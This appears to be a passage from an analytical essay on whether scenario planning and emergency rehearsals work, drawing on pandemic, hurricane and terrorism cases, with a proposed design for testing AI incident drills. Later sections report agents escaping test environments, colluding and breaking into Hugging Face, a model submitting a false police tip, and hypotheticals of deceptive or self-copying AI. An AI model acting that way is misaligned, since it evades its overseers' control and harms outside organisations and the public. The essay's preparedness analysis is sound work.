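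These are instructions for use, but the office doesn't name a law, budget or contract that changed because departments used its first scenarios. Nor does the health department in its published account of adapting the new set. Officials may have changed decisions without saying so, since advice to ministers is usually private. The revised set is also only months old, and Shell needed years. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the first set, which officials have had since 2023.

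A few kinds of document would show that the scenarios had affected a decision, and any of them would be much more informative than the number of workshops held. A department could publish an assessment of a proposed law that compared its effects in all five scenarios and explained what officials changed as a result. A minister could answer a parliamentary question by listing the decisions that the scenarios had informed. Auditors could pick ten large AI purchases and check whether anyone had tested them against a future in which Britain lost access to the supplier.

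Evidence from other countries is similarly thin, with CISA's playbook among the few concrete products of an AI exercise.

### What separates use from neglect

Guides to scenario planning mostly advise planners to find someone with a decision to make, deliver the scenarios before the decision, repeat the exercise and connect it to the budget. The evidence for each part of this advice differs.

**An owner** has the most support. Shell's leaders ignored scenarios that a few planners had written without them, and the managers at the water utility had no decision in mind when they received theirs. But an owner isn't enough. The director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a new strategy, and the leadership still rejected the scenarios. Owners can also make scenarios worse. Balarezo and Nielsen warn that powerful people may exclude views they dislike or use the process for their own agendas,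 and Schoemaker and Phadnis think that Shell's later scenarios, which leaders liked better, were perhaps less farsighted. A minister who has promised an economic boom is the right person to own a decision about AI spending, but someone else should probably choose the scenarios.

**Timing** has less evidence behind it. The Coast Guard's 2022 games fit the advice well, but they are one example, and nobody has compared them with similar games held at a worse time. The argument for good timing is still convincing, because a department that has just signed a five-year contract for an AI system can do little with a scenario that suggests the contract was a mistake.

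Shell and the Coast Guard both **repeat** their scenario exercises, and the Financial Reporting Council recommends doing so. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, made it routine. Every quarter, 15 experts assessed about 100 signs of change, picked the 20 or 30 most relevant, and debated those with managers. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that this helped the agency notice a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags and adjust its logistics plans sooner. However, organisations tend to repeat what they already find useful, so repetition may be a result of success as much as a cause. The water utility's experience suggests that a disappointing first exercise makes a second one harder to arrange. *Foresight in the Federal Government* (First Branch Forecast, 2020) notes that support can also disappear when leaders change.

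The case for **linking scenarios to budgets** rests mostly on the opinions of people who run scenario programmes. The manager of the Coast Guard's Evergreen programme told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that the Coast Guard benefits from identifying problems early and linking them to missing capabilities and then to its budget. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Linking foresight to decision making* also advises agencies to connect foresight to the annual budget process. Without this link, the American homeland-security scenarios produced a list of capabilities but no clear way to decide which to fund first.

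Advice to give people something they can do about a scenario's threats is less common, but may matter more for AI. Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described in 2002 how a scenario exercise failed at a company, and the European Environment Agency's reviewers concluded from this that managers may reject scenarios containing threats they have no workable way to meet. Take-Off, in which a deceptive AI controls critical systems, is this kind of scenario for most officials. A transport department can't solve the problem of AI with hidden goals, but it can find out which signalling systems depend on a single AI supplier and how long the trains could run without that supplier. Giving officials a task of that size would probably prompt more action than making the scenario more frightening.

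Nearly all of this advice comes from people who reviewed exercises after learning how they had turned out. Organisers could get better evidence cheaply by asking officials to write down beforehand what they intend to do about each decision they face. They could then randomly assign half the teams to the exercise and half to an ordinary planning meeting of the same length. If officials later changed six of 20 plans after the exercise and four of 20 after the meeting, the scenarios would account for about two of the six changes. With so few plans, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the British government would need to pool results from many departments.

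## Do rehearsals help when a crisis comes?

A few real emergencies have come soon after exercises for similar ones, and investigators have compared the two. Rehearsals seem to fail in three ways. Some prepare people for the wrong emergency. Others cover the right one but lead to no action, or to action that gradually stops.

### The wrong pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people from across British government and the health service took part in the three-day Exercise Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the exercise showed that hospitals, social care and the services that handle deaths couldn't expand enough to cope, and that people relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of the written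 plans.

COVID then tested something Cygnus had skipped. By week seven the imaginary virus had already spread widely, so nobody practised stopping it.

Exercise Alice, in February of the same year, dealt with MERS, a deadly disease caused, like Covid-19, by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine, isolation at home and South Korea's response to an outbreak in 2015. But the imaginary outbreak reached only 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 contacts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had combined the coronavirus in Alice with the pandemic scale of Cygnus and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that spread that widely. Before 2020, no exercise in any part of the United Kingdom had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

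Ministers had asked for broader planning. In February 2017 a Cabinet sub-committee agreed that officials should write detailed scenarios for pandemics with different characteristics, and should consider whether non-essential workers ought to stay at home. Officials left both out of the work plan they drew up two months later. The scenario was neglected because the request wasn't carried out, not because nobody had thought of it.

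An exercise about the wrong disease can still be useful, because a shortage of hospital beds is much the same problem whichever virus causes it. Similarly, America's emergency planning focused heavily on terrorism, but most of the capabilities in it suited every kind of disaster. The wrong scenario does the most harm when the real emergency needs a different response from the one rehearsed, as COVID did.

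The United States had much less time to learn from its own rehearsal. In August 2019 the federal health department finished Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an imagined influenza pandemic that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Its draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and too little domestic production of protective equipment. Both problems recurred when COVID arrived a few months later, which is good evidence that exercises find real weaknesses. But nobody can build factories in a few months, so the episode doesn't show much about whether officials would have fixed those weaknesses with more time.

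### Lessons without an owner

Alice produced 12 actions. The health department was supposed to assign them but assigned none. Officials partly completed some, but never produced a planned briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak or a comparison of quarantine with isolation at home. Neither would have needed much money. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

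South Korea had learned from the MERS outbreak itself. It then added isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing fast, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people with COVID. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't reliably measure how much the missing paper harmed Britain's response.

New Orleans is the more painful case because the planners there chose the right scenario. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes a week of workshops in July 2004 in which more than 300 participants worked through a slow hurricane that flooded the city, left 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after it struck, and knocked out hospital generators. Katrina did most of this 13 months later. The exercise's estimate of 67,000 deaths was far too high, but two days before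 landfall, FEMA, the federal emergency agency, warned in briefing slides that Katrina's effects would be worse than Pam's.

Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise. Louisiana's planners had only six weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan. FEMA thought their first proposal was too expensive, so the planners cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies and plans had already covered. In September 2004, FEMA postponed a follow-up session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of the $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project.

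When participants met again in July 2005, they reported that transport planning was less than 10 percent done. They agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane made landfall. No level of government arranged this. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA two days before Katrina, about when the buses should have been in position.

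As planned, rescuers took people from the floodwater to patches of dry ground, where buses were supposed to collect them and drive them to medical triage sites. Crews saved thousands of people this way, but many then waited for days without food or water because no buses came.

The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* attributes deaths to the incomplete evacuation before the storm, the topic the planners had cut. Officials had 56 hours' warning but didn't order everyone out of New Orleans until 19 hours before landfall. It is hard to know whether another workshop would have changed that decision, but a signed contract with a bus company would have helped whatever the mayor decided.

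Pam probably still did some good. On the night before landfall, FEMA staff went through the draft plan and found federal tasks that nobody had started. The contractor's chief executive told the Senate that the planning saved lives, though she had an interest in saying so. FEMA's former director of response also thought things would have gone worse without it.

### How follow-up fades

Cygnus led to action at first. In March 2017 the British government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which produced a draft law and did some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. But the sub-committee that had asked for the board never met again. The board didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, nearly four years after the exercise, 14 of its 22 lessons were still incomplete.

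Brexit explains only part of this. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018 and had missed that deadline before no-deal planning peaked. As early as August 2017, a senior official warned that the health department wasn't committing enough resources.

The no-deal planning also helped in some ways. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to pandemic work, and it understood medical supply chains better. Two ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this had made the country "match fit", although they had an interest in defending the decision.

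An unfinished programme can be worse than none if it reassures people. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he took comfort from the board because it seemed to show that everything was under control. Yet a few months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year.

Officials also kept rediscovering the same problems. A 2003 exercise on SARS, another coronavirus disease, had already highlighted contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity, but the lessons were forgotten as staff and ministers moved on. The inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what. This would make it easier for anyone who checked to see when work had stopped.

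### Two rehearsals in Manchester

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises about similar attacks. Exercise Elsa was a discussion around a table, while Exercise Socrates had ambulance and hospital staff deal with 187 simulated casualties in real time.

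Both exercises tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers wouldn't have to phone round. The plan was still unfinished in May. Managers used it that night because Socrates had made them confident that the hospitals could cope.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, interviewed 21 people who responded to the bombing. One clinician kept space in the operating theatres for head injuries because of the Socrates exercise, and was sure this had saved lives. Others said the exercise had exposed a problem with blood supplies, which staff fixed before the attack.

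Their survey is less impressive. It compared 36 health workers who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who hadn't. The groups clearly differed on only one of 18 questions about training, teamwork, equipment and performance. People who had rehearsed felt better prepared by their training. They rated their own performance at 4.06 on average, compared with 3.94 for the others.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence", which goes too far. All the data came from the responders' own accounts, and nobody compared patient outcomes. But the survey could understate the benefit, because people who hadn't rehearsed worked beside colleagues who had, and some said they were glad of it.

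The live exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the discussion, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who took part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who took part in Elsa said the same, and three of those five had also taken part in Socrates. The numbers are small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders while Socrates involved more hands-on staff. Still, the result is a little worrying for AI, where most exercises are discussions.

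The police and fire services had rehearsed too, but it helped them much less. In May 2016 they took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack on a Manchester shopping centre. The force duty officer, the police inspector who runs the first response, couldn't keep up with the work, and the same thing happened in the Arena bombing a year later. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*, Sir John Saunders, the chair of the public inquiry, called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". The inspector on duty at the bombing denied that the work had overwhelmed him, but Saunders concluded that he "simply had too much to do".

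The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters arrived an hour and a half late in the exercise. After the real bomb, they took more than two hours to arrive.

The hospitals' rehearsal was more recent, which probably helped. One responder remembered panicking for a couple of minutes, finding an instruction card and then working "like clockwork", but wasn't sure this would have happened six months after the training. Forgetting doesn't explain the police failure, though. The inquiry found that the force knew by 2017 that the duty officer could become overloaded, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises 'unreservedly' for 'inadequate' response to Manchester Arena bombing*.

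A better explanation may be that the hospital staff could fix their own problems. Improving the blood supply took a few people who had been at the exercise, whereas relieving the duty officer meant reorganising work across a police force. If so, AI exercises will bring improvements fastest when they expose faults that the participants have the power to correct.

### What researchers have measured

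Evidence like this is rare because most researchers stop measuring when the exercise ends. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) screened 2,441 records for *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* and found 13 studies that met their criteria, one of which was a randomised trial.

| What the study measured | Studies (of 13) |
|---|---|
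| Participants' reactions | 10 |
| What participants learned | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Later behaviour at work | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | 3 |

Some studies measured several of these. Only one, Skryabina and colleagues' study of Manchester, followed participants into a real emergency. Another tested whether people remembered what they had learned, but only a week later.

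The quality of the evidence is also a problem. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described only one exercise each. The people who developed an exercise often drew the lessons from it themselves. Only six studies gave enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers wanted advice on how to run exercises and excluded studies that reported only outcomes, so the full literature is larger.

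The evidence from other reviews isn't much stronger. In an earlier scoping review, Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found that participants felt better prepared and understood their roles better, but that only a few studies reported effects on real emergencies. About three-quarters of the research came from the United States. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* found 20 studies over two decades of full-scale exercises, the largest kind. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing exercises are effective.

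None of this means that exercises don't work. People do seem to leave them better informed and more confident. But ignorance wasn't the main problem in the cases where exercises failed. Planners in New Orleans knew they needed buses, and the Manchester police knew about the duty officer, so both groups would have scored very well on a quiz at the end of their exercises.

### The AI incidents of July 2026

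AI companies had their own unplanned test in July 2026, when AI agents left test environments and entered outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described models that broke into real systems because a configuration mistake had connected their supposed simulation to the internet.

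Exercises had covered something like the Hugging Face break-in, but probably without the people who most needed the practice. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, the players facing rogue agents acted as advisers to the president. In a real break-in of this kind, engineers at the AI company and at the organization attacked have to respond first, by working out what is happening and cutting off the agents' access. The Hurricane Pam exercise left a similar gap between the officials who could picture the flood and the people who could send buses.

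These findings don't show who first noticed the break-in at Hugging Face or whether any earlier exercise shaped the response, so the incident isn't evidence for or against rehearsals.

A smaller case better shows how slow detection can be. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Most tabletop exercises can't reveal this weakness because they begin with a facilitator announcing that something has gone wrong.

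Governments have similar gaps. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers. They argue that a government should already know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. As of August 2026, they knew of no resource that systematically matched a wide range of AI scenarios with the capabilities needed to respond.

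The failures to follow up on exercises in other fields would probably recur with AI, since they had little to do with viruses or floods. An AI exercise can just as easily produce actions that nobody is responsible for and a board that stops meeting. The successes may be harder to repeat. Manchester's hospitals treat injured people every day, so the exercises there mainly had to improve coordination, but hardly anyone has practical experience of shutting down a widely used AI model. Software companies do deal with outages and intrusions all the time, though, and an exercise could build on those routines.

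AI agents can do damage within hours, which leaves little time to improvise and makes rehearsal more valuable. But they also change so quickly that a drill about last year's agents may prepare people for the wrong emergency.

### How to test AI exercises

A proper test would measure what organisations can do before and after an exercise, and compare them with organisations that haven't done one yet. The test could include, for example, 24 AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies.

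The test would start with an audit. Each organisation would have to show who answers an urgent report at three in the morning, who may shut down a model, and how staff would trace what an agent had done outside the company. Auditors should ask for proof, such as a working phone number or a log, because people tend to assume that somebody else has dealt with these things.

The organisers would then randomly assign the 24 organisations to three groups of eight, which would have their exercises four months apart. Groups still waiting for their exercise would serve as a comparison. Every organisation would eventually have an exercise, which matters because the transport agencies that worked with Phadnis and colleagues refused to have a control group. It is better to assign whole organisations than individuals, since people who have rehearsed help colleagues who haven't, as they did in Manchester.

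All 24 would also face unannounced drills every four months. A message might arrive on a Sunday night saying that one of the organisation's agents had broken into a hospital's computers. Observers would record how long it took for someone to read the message, for someone with authority to take charge, and for staff to cut off the agent's access. A simple scripted program should play the agent, given what happened when companies tested real ones in July. Some drills should involve a different emergency from the one in the exercise, to check whether the preparation helps only with the emergency that was rehearsed.

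Greater Manchester has tried some of this. Its fire service, GMFRS, lists a "no-notice" terrorism exercise and a shared radio channel that control rooms test three times a day. AI companies and governments could easily copy the radio test by calling each other's emergency numbers once a week.

Finally, the organisers would **track every corrective action**, with a named owner and a deadline for each. They would count an action as complete only when someone had shown that the fix worked. By a looser standard, eight of the 22 actions from Cygnus were complete after nearly four years.

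One round of drills with 24 organisations could detect only a very large effect. If 30 percent of unrehearsed organisations and 60 percent of rehearsed ones cut off the agent within an hour, researchers would need about 42 organisations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the drills would help, but less than adding organisations, because results from the same organisation will tend to be similar. The organisers could also recruit banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI agents.

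The drills would teach people something too, so organisations waiting for an exercise would probably improve. The comparison would therefore measure what the exercise adds to the drills. If it adds nothing, organisers could drop the exercise and keep the drills, which are cheaper.

The drills should continue for at least a year after the last exercise to show how quickly the benefits fade. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. A three-year gap is almost certainly too long for AI, but nobody has measured whether the right interval is three months or a year.
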